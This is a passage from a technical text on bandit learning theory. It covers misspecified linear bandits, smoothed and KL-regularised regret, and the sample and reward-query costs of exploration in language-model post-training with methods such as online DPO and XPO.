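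A needle with a smaller reward is easier to hide. If its reward is δ, the inner products only have to stay below ε/δ, which leaves room for many more directions. Lattimore and colleagues deduce that for some features, finding an action within δ of the best takes at least

½ exp( (d − 1)/8 × (ε/δ)² )

trials on average. This number is enormous when δ is far below ε√d.

### Why about ε√d is achievable

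Lattimore and colleagues also show that a learner can get within a small multiple of ε√d of the best reward, whatever the features. It tries actions from the experimental design described earlier, for which φ(b)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(b) is at most d for every action b. Without noise, the argument is short:

1. The least-squares prediction for b is a weighted average of the observed rewards, in which the reward of action a has weight φ(b)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(a). Weights can be negative or greater than 1.
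2. The average squared weight under the design is φ(b)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(b), which is at most d. The average size of a weight is therefore at most √d.
3. The prediction recovers the linear part of the reward exactly. The nonlinear part changes each observed reward by at most ε, so it changes the prediction by at most ε√d.

Every prediction is then within ε(1 + √d) of the true reward. A learner that takes the action with the highest prediction can lose twice this amount, because it may overrate the chosen action and underrate the best one.

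The ideal design can involve up to d(d + 1)/2 actions. A nearly ideal one needs only about 4d log log d, but √d then becomes √(2d).

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reach a similar guarantee through the eluder dimension. With realizability, the learner can discard any function whose total squared error exceeds a fixed limit. If even the best function in the class can be off by ε in every round, that limit must grow as ε²t after t rounds, or the learner may discard the best function. The confidence widths then stop shrinking before they reach zero.

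### 4,096 features and an error of 0.01

Features often come from the last layer of a neural network, which commonly has thousands of units. Suppose there are d = 4,096 features and a linear function of them is within ε = 0.01 of the true reward for every action, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then ε√d = 0.01 × 64 = 0.64, so predictions can be wrong by almost two thirds of the scale even though the model class is accurate to one hundredth.

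With the constants included, the guarantee is empty, because its limits on the loss exceed 1, the most any learner can lose. The limit is 1.30 for the ideal design and 1.83 for the less demanding one, which uses about 35,000 trials. For the less demanding design to guarantee a loss below 0.1, the class would have to be accurate to about 0.0005.

| Permitted loss δ | Trials required by the lower bound |
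|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84 |
| 0.05 | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 0.02 | 2 × 10⁵⁵ |

The first row adds nothing, because finding a needle among 4,096 exactly perpendicular actions already takes about 2,000 trials. The lower bound exceeds that number only for losses below about 0.08. So in this example the learner is not guaranteed to achieve a loss of ε√d = 0.64, but a lower loss is not ruled out. These numbers fall in the grey region that Van Roy and Dong describe between the two results.

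In that case, the achievable accuracy depends on the features. For a budget of q trials, Lattimore and colleagues choose the q actions that best limit how large a linear function can be on the other actions. Let λ be the largest possible ratio of the function's maximum over all actions to its maximum over those q. Without noise, q trials are enough to estimate every reward to within about ε(1 + 2λ), but not to within ε(1 + λ). With a single feature, trying the action with the largest feature value gives λ = 1, so the error is at most about 3ε.

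### Which errors disappear with more trials

For linear rewards with noise, the best general regret bounds have the form

d√T + ε√d·T

up to logarithms. Dividing by T gives the average loss per round. With ten features and ε = 0.01, the two parts are as follows, ignoring constants:

| Rounds T | Estimation error, d/√T | Misspecification, ε√d |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
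| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.032 |

More trials average out the noise and give more precise estimates of the weights, but they don't shrink the gap between the true reward and the best linear fit. After about d/ε² rounds, this misspecification accounts for most of the bound.

Lattimore and colleagues obtain this bound for a fixed set of actions with an algorithm that runs in phases. In each phase, the learner tries the remaining actions in proportions set by an experimental design, fits the weights and drops actions whose predicted reward is too low. It then doubles the number of trials and repeats.

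The second term persists only while the learner relies on the model. If the learner tries one action many times, the average of that action's rewards approaches its true value, however wrong the linear prediction is. A learner that ignores the features has an average loss of about √(K/T), which falls to zero as T grows. With 10,000 actions, the loss drops below 0.032 after about ten million rounds. With 10¹⁰⁰ actions, it never does in practice, and the errors on untried actions remain.

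Prediction problems don't have this difficulty. If the test examples come from the same distribution as the n training examples, the average squared error of a linear fit is of order d/n + ε², where the ε² term isn't multiplied by d.

A learner looking for high rewards, however, moves towards actions that were rare in its data. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that ordinary least squares can then multiply the misspecification error by the density ratio, which measures how much more common an example is in testing than in training. The paper gives a more robust regression method that avoids this. But the ratio is infinite for an action that never occurs in the training data, so better regression alone cannot find a single high-reward action hidden among many untried ones.

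### When the learner does not know ε

A learner that knows ε can compensate for the misspecification by exploring more. Lattimore and colleagues added this extra exploration to LinUCB, the optimistic algorithm for linear rewards, which can otherwise fail when the available actions change from round to round. They left open whether a learner could match the bound in that setting without knowing ε.

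*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) showed that an algorithm can adapt to the misspecification level ε without being given it. The method runs about log T copies of a bandit algorithm, each tuned to a different guess of ε. For a million rounds, there are 13 copies, with guesses of about 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and so on. A master algorithm treats the copies as actions in another bandit problem and gradually chooses the one with the highest reward more often. The combination has regret of order d√T log T + ε√d·T.

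The result assumes that the average reward function stays the same over time and that the learner has a regression routine with small cumulative error. Contexts and action sets can follow any sequence that does not depend on the learner's choices. The method does not need to know ε, but misspecification still adds to the regret. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends a guarantee of this kind to contexts that depend on earlier ones, and misspecification adds to the regret there too.

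### Average errors and harmless errors

Uniform misspecification is the largest error over all contexts and actions, even if it occurs in a context that almost never comes up. Foster and colleagues instead take the largest error over the available actions in each round, square it, average over rounds and take the square root. If the model is off by 0.1 in one round out of a hundred and exact otherwise, the uniform error is 0.1 but this average is 0.01, which makes the misspecification term in the regret bound ten times smaller.

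The average still uses the largest error over actions in each round. Averaging over actions as well would hide the errors that matter. A model that predicts 0 for a million actions, one of which gives a reward of 1, has a root-mean-square error of only 0.001, yet its one error is on the only action worth taking. Bounds for average error without shared features also depend on the number of actions. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) reports an extra regret of order ε√K·T for one such method. With a million actions, this bound is useless unless ε is below about 0.001.

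Liu and colleagues instead relax the accuracy requirement on bad actions. They assume that the model's error on each action is at most ρ times the action's gap, which is how far its true reward falls below the best. The model can therefore be quite wrong about bad actions but must be exact at the best one. With ρ of order 1/√d, a phased algorithm has regret of order √T, with no term linear in T. Ordinary LinUCB also achieves √T, but it needs a smaller ρ, of order 1/(d√(log T)).

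The proof bounds the regret due to misspecification by a fraction of the total regret. If that fraction is one half, for example, the total is at most twice the regret due to estimation. The model errors the learner encounters also shrink as it moves towards better actions. But the condition is hard to meet when there are many features. With d = 4,096 features, 1/√d is about 0.016, so, ignoring constants, the model may be off by only about 0.008 on an action that loses half a point.

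A class that can identify the best action but predicts rewards poorly does not guarantee efficient learning. Du and colleagues construct tasks with H successive choices in which a linear rule picks the best action in every state by a clear margin. A learner that knows such a rule exists can still need a number of attempts exponential in the smaller of H and d.

*Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) gives a guarantee for finding every action within a set distance of the best, provided the model's error is below the margin divided by 2√d. Here d is the number of features, and the margin is how clearly the good actions pass the threshold. With a margin of 0.1 and 4,096 features, the error must be below 0.0008.

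### Enlarging the class as data arrive

A learner can also begin with a simple class and move to richer ones when it stops fitting. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (2019) gave an early guarantee of this kind for nested linear classes. *Optimal Model Selection in Contextual Bandits with Many Classes via Offline Oracles* (Krishnamurthy and Athey, 2021) extends the idea to general classes. After each batch of data, its algorithm fits both the simpler classes and the full collection to one part of the batch, then compares their errors on the rest. If the simpler classes do clearly worse, the algorithm rules them out and explores more.

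Let d now measure the complexity of the simplest class that contains the true reward function. The regret is of order d² + √(KdT), up to logarithms. The d² term accounts for the regret from exploring too little before the learner notices that the simpler classes are wrong. It disappears if a wrong class would look wrong however the learner chose actions.

The method still assumes realizability, but only in the sense that at least one class in a collection contains the true reward function. The collection can be infinite, which makes the assumption easier to accept. The algorithm also needs contexts drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the factor of √K restricts it to moderate numbers of actions. For example, if only one of many actions gives a reward, a class that predicts 0 everywhere fits perfectly until the learner happens to try that action, so the test has nothing to detect.

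In general, an algorithm also cannot adapt to the right class without weakening some of its guarantees. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, study nested classes of policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each context. They prove that no algorithm can match the best guarantee for every class at once, even when contexts and rewards come from fixed distributions.

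With linear models, enlarging the class means adding features, which lowers ε but raises √d. A lower ε can be misleading, because adding more of the random features that hid the needle also lowers it, even though they contain no information about the reward. For a million actions, about 11,000 of these features give an ε of 0.1 and about 44,000 give 0.05, but ε√d is 10.5 in both cases. New features improve the guarantee only if they reduce ε faster than 1/√d.

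### Deliberately incomplete models

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) object that uniform misspecification requires a model to be nearly right everywhere, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside certain regions. They instead let a model specify a set of possible outcome distributions for each action. The environment may choose any distribution in the set in each round, even in response to the learner's past behaviour. A household robot's model could make precise predictions about objects but set only loose limits on what people might do.

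Some model in the class must still be true, but it can be incomplete. The learner's benchmark is also lower. It is the highest expected reward that the model guarantees for any action, where the guarantee for an action is the lowest expected reward the model allows. If a true model guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from some treatment, and no other true model guarantees more, the learner's average must approach 0.7 or better. If the treatment actually achieves 0.8, the learner doesn't have to obtain the extra 0.1.

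When models are incomplete, checking an estimate against a model can miss an overestimate. If a model guarantees only a reward of at least 0.7, a prediction of 0.9 and an observed reward of 0.8 are both consistent with it. Appel and Kosoy therefore set the estimates through an artificial betting market. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the estimates conflict with it. Another, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the estimates are too high. Because the total wealth is fixed, no bettor can keep winning, so both kinds of error stay limited in total.

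They combine these estimates with a version of the DEC for incomplete models. For an incomplete version of linear bandits, they obtain regret of order √T against the lower benchmark. Their general upper and lower bounds do not match, and their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Using incomplete models does not remove the needle problem either. Suppose we replace each linear function with a band containing all reward functions within ε of it, so that some band is certain to contain the true reward function. The band for the correct needle guarantees a reward of at least 1 − ε from that action, so the learner must still find the needle to compete with this benchmark.

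## Easier goals: smoothed regret and sampling from a regularised target

When rewards have no usable structure across actions, a learner with far fewer trials than actions cannot expect to find the best one, but it can still achieve easier goals. One is to do about as well as choices spread over many good actions. Another is to sample from a distribution that favours good actions but stays close to a known starting distribution.

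### Competing with a spread of good actions

Fix a reference distribution μ over the actions. It might be uniform, or it might come from a model that already proposes sensible actions. A distribution Q is h-smoothed, for some h between 0 and 1, if it never gives an action more than 1/h times its reference probability:

Q(a) ≤ μ(a)/h for every action a

Smoothed regret compares the learner with the best such distribution for each context:

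Regretₕ(T) = Σₜ [ max_Q E_{a∼Q} f⋆(xₜ, a) − f⋆(xₜ, aₜ) ]

The best Q puts as much probability as allowed on the actions with the highest rewards. If the reference is uniform, Q's average reward is the average over the best fraction h of all actions. With K actions and h = 1/K, that fraction contains only the best action, so smoothed regret equals ordinary regret. With h = 1, the learner only has to match the average reward of an action picked at random.

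*Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) defined smoothed regret as an alternative to assuming that nearby actions have similar rewards. Its benchmark smooths every policy in one fixed way. Zhu and Mineiro's *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (2022) introduced the stronger version above, which allows the best h-smoothed distribution in every context.

### A billion actions at the price of a thousand

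With a billion actions, a uniform reference and h = 0.001, the benchmark is the average reward of the best million actions. If the context never changes, a learner can draw N actions from the reference and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on only those N.

To bound the loss, suppose we keep each drawn action a with probability h·Q(a)/μ(a), which is never more than 1. Each draw is then kept with probability h, and a kept action follows the distribution Q exactly. The chance that none of the N draws is kept is at most e^(−hN), so the expected reward of the best of the N actions is at most e^(−hN) below that of Q. With N = 6,908, the shortfall is at most 0.001.

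Over 100 million rounds, the √(KT) regret bound for N actions is about 831,000, or 0.008 per round. For all one billion actions, it would be 316 million, which is more than the number of rounds.

When contexts change, the good actions may change with them, and the learner needs a reward model to carry information from one context to the next. Zhu and Mineiro's algorithm, SmoothIGW, adapts inverse gap weighting to this case. In each round it does the following:

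1. Fit the reward model to past data and find the action with the highest predicted reward.
2. Draw one action a from the reference.
3. Take a with probability 1/(1 + h·s·gap(a)), and otherwise take the action with the highest prediction.

Here gap(a) and s mean the same as in the original rule. With a uniform reference and h = 1/K, the draw leads to action a with probability 1/(K + s·gap(a)), as in inverse gap weighting.

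The benchmark gives an action at most 1/h times its reference probability, while the learner tries a promising action almost as often as the reference does. The learner's data therefore cover the promising part of any benchmark distribution to within a factor of about 1/h. Zhu and Mineiro use this to show that the DEC is of order 1/(hγ), instead of K/γ for K unrelated actions. Their regret bound is

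Regretₕ(T) ≤ √(4T·Reg/h)

where Reg is the extra squared error of the fitted model compared with the best function in the class, summed over rounds. For a finite class, it is of order log |F|.

Suppose the class contains a billion functions, so log |F| is about 20.7, and Reg has the same value. With h = 0.001 and 100 million rounds, the bound is 2.9 million, or 0.029 per round. The corresponding value of s is about 139,000. With that value, when the learner draws an action with a gap of 0.1, it takes it about 7 per cent of the time, and when the gap is 0.5, about 1.4 per cent of the time.

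The amount of exploration needed no longer depends on the number of actions, but the regression error Reg still can. If the class contains every possible reward function on K unrelated actions, Reg grows in proportion to K.

No algorithm can improve on √(T/h) by more than logarithmic factors, because with h = 1/K it would then beat the lower bound for ordinary regret. *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2020) gives an earlier efficient method that explores at random in a small share of rounds. Its regret is of order (T² log |Π|/h)^(1/3), where Π is its class of policies. For the numbers above and a billion policies, that is 5.9 million before constants, compared with 1.4 million for SmoothIGW. The batch method of Qin and Zhang has the same rate as SmoothIGW and performed about as well in their experiments.

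### Cartoon captions and an unknown h

Zhu and Mineiro tested their method on 10,025 captions from the *New Yorker* cartoon contest. Each caption was an action, and its average rating was the chance of a reward. The learner had 100,000 rounds and no access to the text. Because 54 captions tied for the top rating, setting h to 54/10,025 makes smoothed and ordinary regret the same. The effective number of actions is then about 186, which lowers √(KT) from 31,700 to 4,300. The method matched the best earlier algorithm for problems with several best actions.

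They also turned five regression datasets into bandit problems in which the action is a number between 0 and 1 and the loss is its distance from the right answer. Their method's average loss was clearly lower than the 2020 method's on four datasets and about equal on the fifth. They tuned the settings for each dataset with hindsight.

In the caption experiment, the learner did not know how many captions were tied. A master algorithm ran eight copies of SmoothIGW with different settings and learned which to favour. The theoretical guarantee for this approach is weaker. One version gives a regret bound of order √T/h for every h at once, instead of √(T/h), which makes the bound about 32 times as large when h is 0.001. Improving the bound for some values of h makes it worse for others.

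A bound on smoothed regret also gives a bound on ordinary regret when good actions are not rare. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and moving it by a distance z changes the reward by at most L·z. Then the average reward over an interval of width h around the best action is at most Lh below the best reward, so ordinary regret is at most smoothed regret plus LhT. Choosing h near T^(−1/3) makes both terms of order T^(2/3), which is the optimal rate in one dimension.

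### A target that stays close to the reference

Smoothing puts a hard cap on how far the benchmark can move from the reference. The other approach charges for moving. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(π‖μ) = E_{a∼π} ln(π(a)/μ(a))

Leaving out the context, the learner's objective is

J(π) = E_{a∼π} f⋆(a) − β·KL(π‖μ)

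and the distribution that maximises it is the reference reweighted by exponentiated reward:

π⋆(a) = μ(a)·exp(f⋆(a)/β) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nearly all training of language models on human feedback uses this objective, according to *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The reference is the model before this training, and the penalty helps preserve abilities it already has.

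Here, as is usual in work on language models, β is the weight of the penalty. It acts as a temperature, so a low β concentrates the target on the best actions. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, use β for the inverse temperature, so their β = 10 corresponds to β = 0.1 here.

If the doctor's three treatments have true rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the reference is uniform and β = 0.1, the target gives them probabilities of 1.6, 11.7 and 86.7 per cent. Its average reward is 0.77, so even a doctor who samples from it exactly loses 0.03 points per round on average compared with always giving the best treatment.

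### Why errors are squared

Substituting the formula for π⋆ into the objective shows exactly how much a learner loses by sampling from another distribution π:

J(π⋆) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π⋆)

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh call the sum of these losses over all rounds the sampling regret. Suppose the learner uses estimates g in place of the true rewards and samples from the distribution π_g that they induce. Let e(a) = g(a) − f⋆(a) be the overestimate for action a. Averaging over the learner's own samples,

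KL(π_g‖π⋆) = E[e]/β + ln E[exp(−e/β)]

An optimistic learner uses upper confidence bounds as its estimates, so e is never negative. For x ≥ 0, exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2, and ln u is at most u − 1. The logarithm above is therefore at most −E[e]/β + E[e²]/(2β²). The terms in E[e] cancel, which leaves

loss per round ≤ E[e²]/(2β)

The cancellation occurs because only differences between estimates affect the distribution. If the learner overrated every action by the same amount, the change in Z would cancel the error and the distribution would stay the same. Uneven errors do change the distribution, but the target maximises a smooth objective, so a small deviation from it lowers the objective very little.

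For example, with two equally good actions, a uniform reference and β = 0.2, overrating one action by 0.1 adds about 0.006 to the regularised regret per round. Overrating it by 0.01 adds about 0.00006, a hundred times less.

The overestimate is at most the confidence width, which is of order 1/√n after n trials of an unrelated action. Ordinary regret adds up these widths, giving about 2√N over N trials, as before. Sampling regret adds up their squares, and the sum of 1/n is about ln N. At a fixed temperature, sampling regret can therefore grow like log T, while the standard bound on ordinary regret grows like √T.

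Earlier analyses did not show this because they dropped the penalty terms and summed the widths. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) obtained a faster rate in the accuracy, but its bound also included a squared coverage coefficient for the reference. Zhao and colleagues used optimism to remove the dependence on coverage and obtained regret of order (d/β)·log(|F|T), where d is a version of the eluder dimension. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh extended the argument to a learner that samples a reward function from its beliefs, and to action sets that change from round to round.

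Zhao and colleagues connect the logarithmic rate with the observation that language models improve a great deal from tens of thousands of samples. But their bound contains an eluder dimension, which can be enormous for neural reward models, so the bound alone cannot explain the observation.

The penalty alone does not remove the dependence on the number of actions either. For K unrelated actions, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on regret of order (K/β)·log² T and a nearly matching lower bound. In its hard case, half of the actions have rewards slightly above or below 1/2. Misjudging one of them adds little regret, because the target gives each action only about 1/K of the probability, but the learner has to get about K/2 of them right. Ignoring constants, with a billion actions and β = 0.1, K/β falls below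 √(KT) only after about 10¹¹ rounds, and the factor log² T delays this to more than 10¹⁷ rounds.

### How the advantage fades as the temperature falls

The squared errors come with a factor of 1/β, so they matter more at low temperatures. The same formula for the KL divergence also gives a loss of at most E[e] per round, whatever the temperature. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh combine the two into a bound of order

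min{ √(DT), D/β }

up to logarithms, where D is the eluder-type dimension multiplied by the size of the confidence set. For linear rewards, D is about the square of the number of features. With ten features and a million rounds, √(DT) is 10,000.

| Temperature β | D/β | Smaller bound at a million rounds | Rounds until D/β is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
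| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 (equal) | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |

As β approaches zero, the target concentrates on the best actions and the task becomes an ordinary bandit problem. For unrelated actions, Ji and colleagues prove that once β falls below about √(K/T), every algorithm has the ordinary bandit regret of order √(KT) on some problem, up to logarithmic factors.

Temperature also determines whether a learner without optimism can correct an underestimate. The greedy doctor got stuck with estimates of 0.57, 0.60 and 0.35, and never retried the best treatment, the one estimated at 0.35. If the doctor instead samples in proportion to exp(estimate/β) with temperature β = 0.1, the best treatment has a probability of 4.6 per cent, and the doctor retries it after about 22 rounds on average. With β = 0.01, this takes about 75 billion rounds. When rewards lie between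 0 and 1, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh's bound for such learners contains an extra factor of e^(1/β), about 22,000 at β = 0.1, which optimism removes.

### What no longer counts as a loss

Smoothing and the KL penalty both limit the ratio of an action's probability under the target to its probability under the reference. Smoothing caps this ratio at 1/h. The coverage coefficient is the largest value of the ratio for a particular target, so it is at most 1/h for an h-smoothed distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty caps the ratio at e^(1/β), so a temperature β of 0.145 guarantees the same cap as h = 0.001.

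An excellent action that is extremely rare under the reference then stays rare under the target. Suppose the reference is uniform over a billion actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 1/2.

| Goal | Target's probability for the needle | Loss per round if the learner never finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | 1 | 0.5 |
| Smoothed, h = 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| KL target, β = 0.1 | 0.00000015 | 0.000000015 |
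| KL target, β = 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.086 |

A learner can have almost no regret under the second or third goal and still earn half a point less than the best action in every round. Lowering the temperature to around β = 0.024 in this example gives the needle a sizeable probability under the target, but the learner then faces the problem of searching for it again. In general, the target's average reward is below that of the best action, a⋆, by at most β·ln(1/μ(a⋆)). To guarantee a shortfall below 0.1 when μ(a⋆) is one in a billion, β must be below about 0.005.

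Smoothing can also discard a rare good action that would have been easy to find. Zhu and Mineiro give the example of linear rewards in which the best action's features are perpendicular to those of all the others. The smoothed benchmark can then be far below the best action's reward, although a linear bandit algorithm would find that action in a number of trials that depends on the number of features. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, therefore uses linear structure where it exists and smoothed benchmarks otherwise.

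Whether an action counts as rare depends on the reference. If the reference gave the needle a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a billion, the benchmark with h = 0.001 could put all its weight on the needle, and a learner that missed it would again incur half a point of regret per round.

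## Language models as bandits: reward queries and sampling cost

For a language model, the reference distribution is the base model, the pre-trained model from which further training starts. A bandit algorithm can usually choose any action, but here the learner can only draw answers from the model at random, because a language model has no search routine like the one Zhu and colleagues used to choose among millions of actions.

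Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore count reward queries and sampling calls separately. A reward query obtains the true score of one answer, for example by having a mathematician read a proof or running a proof checker on it. A sampling call draws one answer from a model, whether or not anyone scores it. A reward query often takes more time or money than a sampling call, so it can make sense to draw a thousand answers and score only two.

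The learner tries to maximise the KL-regularised objective from the last section, averaged over prompts. It must end with a policy (a rule for drawing answers) whose value is within ε of the best possible. Rewards lie between 0 and R, with R = 1 in the examples below.

### Reweighting the base model

Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x. A linear softmax policy reweights these probabilities using d features of the answer:

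π_θ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β) / Z_θ(x)

Here φ(x, y) is the list of features, θ is a list of d weights, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and Z_θ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With θ = 0, the policy is the base model. If the true reward is linear in the features with weights θ⋆, then π_θ⋆ maximises the regularised objective.

Foster and colleagues assume only that some θ⋆ produces the target. This assumption, a form of realizability, implies that the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt is linear in the difference between their features. They chose this class of models because it is about the simplest that still resembles a language model. It corresponds to a network in which training changes only the last layer.

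### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability that the target gives an answer and the probability that the base model gives it:

C = max over x and y of π_θ⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

The coverage coefficient is roughly the number of answers a learner must draw from the base model before getting a good one by chance. The KL penalty keeps it at or below exp(R/β).

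Suppose the one right answer has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and the base model gives the right answer with probability one in a million.

| Penalty weight β | Target's probability for the right answer | Coverage coefficient C | Limit exp(1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00015 | 148 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 21,600 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 998,000 | 485 million |
| 0.02 | 1.000 | 1 million | 5 × 10²¹ |

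The coefficient is close to the smaller of a million and exp(1/β). In the first row it is small only because the target puts little probability on the right answer, so a learner can reach the target without ever finding that answer. When the penalty is weak, the coefficient reflects how rare the right answer is under the base model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that when only the right answer was rewarded, whether training succeeded depended on the base model's initial probability of producing it.

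### Passive exploration: online DPO

A passive learner scores whatever its current model happens to produce. The standard example is online DPO, where DPO stands for "direct preference optimisation". In the version with numerical scores, each round has three steps:

1. Fit θ to all the data so far, so that ⟨θ, φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)⟩ matches the observed difference in score between the two answers in each past pair.
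2. Draw two answers to a new prompt from π_θ.
3. Score both and add them to the data.

The method works with pairs of answers because Z_θ(x) is the same for both and cancels. It scores every answer it draws, so it makes as many reward queries as sampling calls.

Suppose the base model produces the right answer with probability one in a million, and the only feature is 1 for this answer and 0 for all others. Until the learner draws the right answer, both answers in every pair have a feature of 0 and a score of 0, so every value of θ fits the data equally well. The learner therefore stays at θ = 0, keeps sampling from the base model, and scores about a million answers on average before it finds the right one.

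Foster and colleagues cite a proof by Xie and colleagues that online DPO can need about min(C, exp(R/β)) reward queries, even with few features and a modest accuracy target. They add that standard arguments give an upper bound polynomial in C, d and 1/ε. So passive exploration works here, but when coverage is poor it can need many reward queries as well as many samples.

A greedy learner can do better when the answers' features are varied enough. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a learner that sees only which of two answers a person prefers and always plays the policy that is best under its current estimate, with no bonus for exploring. They prove that its regret grows only like (log T)² if the available answers cover the feature space well. Coverage here refers to directions in feature space, not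 the probability of good answers. It plays the same role as the varied contexts that can let a greedy learner succeed without deliberate exploration. The bound also contains a factor of d⁴, which is 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for 4,096 features, so it guarantees little for models of that size.

### Active exploration: XPO

An active learner seeks answers whose scores would be informative. XPO, short for "exploratory preference optimisation", does this by adding a term to the objective that online DPO minimises. The term is a multiple of

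Σᵢ log π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where the yᵢ are past answers drawn from the base model. Among the weights that fit the data, XPO therefore prefers those that make the base model's usual answers less likely.

In the example with one feature and β = 0.05, setting θ = 1 raises the probability of the right answer from one in a million to 99.8 per cent and lowers the probability of all other answers. It is also consistent with every score so far. XPO therefore moves θ towards 1, which is a form of optimism, and the next draw will probably be the right answer.

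The number of reward queries that XPO needs is of order

d² log(1/δ)/ε²

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The coverage coefficient does not appear in the bound. With ten features and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is 10,000. With d = 4,096, a common size for the last layer of a language model, it is about 1.7 billion before constants. The passive method's cost in the worst case, exp(1/β), exceeds 1.7 billion only if β is below about 0.047. The comparison is rough, since the upper bound for online DPO also grows with d. But it suggests that active exploration saves scores only when the features are few or the coverage is extremely poor.

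XPO also has to compute θ. The log-probability of an answer includes −log Z_θ(x), and Z_θ(x) is a sum over all possible answers, including those the learner has never drawn. This term can also make the problem non-convex. The squared error is convex in θ, so moving downhill leads to its minimum, but the bonus is concave, and the sum of the two can have many local minima. When Foster and colleagues wrote, nobody knew how to minimise this sum of error and bonus in polynomial time, even with few possible answers.

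### A hidden answer

XPO reduces the number of scores, but no method that reaches answers only by sampling can avoid the cost of poor coverage altogether. Foster and colleagues prove this with a single prompt and Y possible answers:

- The base model gives a default answer with probability 1 − p. The features of this answer are all 0, and so is its reward.
- It gives a hidden answer with probability p. This answer has a reward of 1, and its feature vector is θ⋆, which has length 1 and points in an unknown direction.
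- The other answers have probability 0 and reward 0.

The reward is exactly linear in the features, so realizability holds. The learner doesn't know an answer's features until it draws that answer, but it may draw from π_θ for any θ with norm at most 1.

The learner can find the hidden answer in three ways. It can submit answers for scoring without drawing them first, which means guessing among Y − 1 candidates. It can draw from the base model, which succeeds with probability p each time. Or it can choose some θ and draw from π_θ, which multiplies the odds of the hidden answer by exp(⟨θ, θ⋆⟩/β).

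The third way helps little unless the learner already knows roughly which θ is right. With β = 1/16 and p = e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000, the right θ multiplies the odds of drawing the hidden answer by nearly nine million. But in 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of θ with a random direction is typically about 1/64, which multiplies the odds by only 1.3. For an even chance, the inner product would have to be about 1/2. By the bound on spherical caps used for ReLU neurons, a random direction achieves this with probability below 10⁻²²². The learner can't improve its guess gradually, because every failed draw returns the default answer, which contains no information about θ⋆.

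Once the hidden answer appears in a sample, its features reveal θ⋆. A learner could therefore solve this problem with a single reward query, but only after thousands of sampling calls.

The theorem covers every algorithm that works whenever the coverage coefficient is at most some limit C⋆. To come within 1/4 of the best value with probability 3/4, such an algorithm must either make at least Y/8 reward queries or make a number of sampling calls of order

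min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C⋆ }

The first option means scoring an eighth of all possible answers, which is out of the question for a language model.

Foster and colleagues summarise the result as the smaller of C and exp(R/β), but the theorem has 1/(2β) in the exponent, which gives the square root of exp(1/β). The exponent is halved because the target incurs a KL penalty for making a rare answer common. If the answer's original probability is p, the target's value is about 1 − β ln(1/p). At p = exp(−1/β), the penalty would cancel the whole reward and finding the answer would gain almost nothing, whereas at p = exp(−1/(2β)) half the reward remains.

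The term exp(β²d/2) drops out when d is at least 1/β³, which for 4,096 features means β must be at least 1/16. For smaller β the stated bound becomes very weak, but the same construction supports a much stronger one. The proof treats any θ whose inner product with θ⋆ exceeds β as certain to succeed. Averaging the factor exp(⟨θ, θ⋆⟩/β) over all directions of θ⋆ is more accurate. The inner product is nearly normal with variance 1/d, so this average is at most exp(1/(2β²d)). The number of sampling calls is then at least of order 1/p divided by the average.

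| β | 1/p = exp(1/(2β)) | Theorem's bound for d = 4,096 | Bound from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 55 | 55 | 54 |
| 1/16 | 2,981 | 2,981 | 2,889 |
| 1/32 | 8.9 million | 7 | 7.8 million |

These figures omit a constant factor and assume that C⋆ is at least 1/p. They show that the number of samples needed follows the coverage coefficient well beyond the stated range of β.

The construction has only one prompt, which limits how far the bound applies. With many prompts, a learner could find θ⋆ from easy prompts whose good answers are common. If it could also sample from π_θ, it could then quickly find good answers to hard prompts, however rare those answers are under the base model. The bound applies to prompts whose good answers depend on features that no easier prompt has tested.

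### SpannerSampling: draw many, score few

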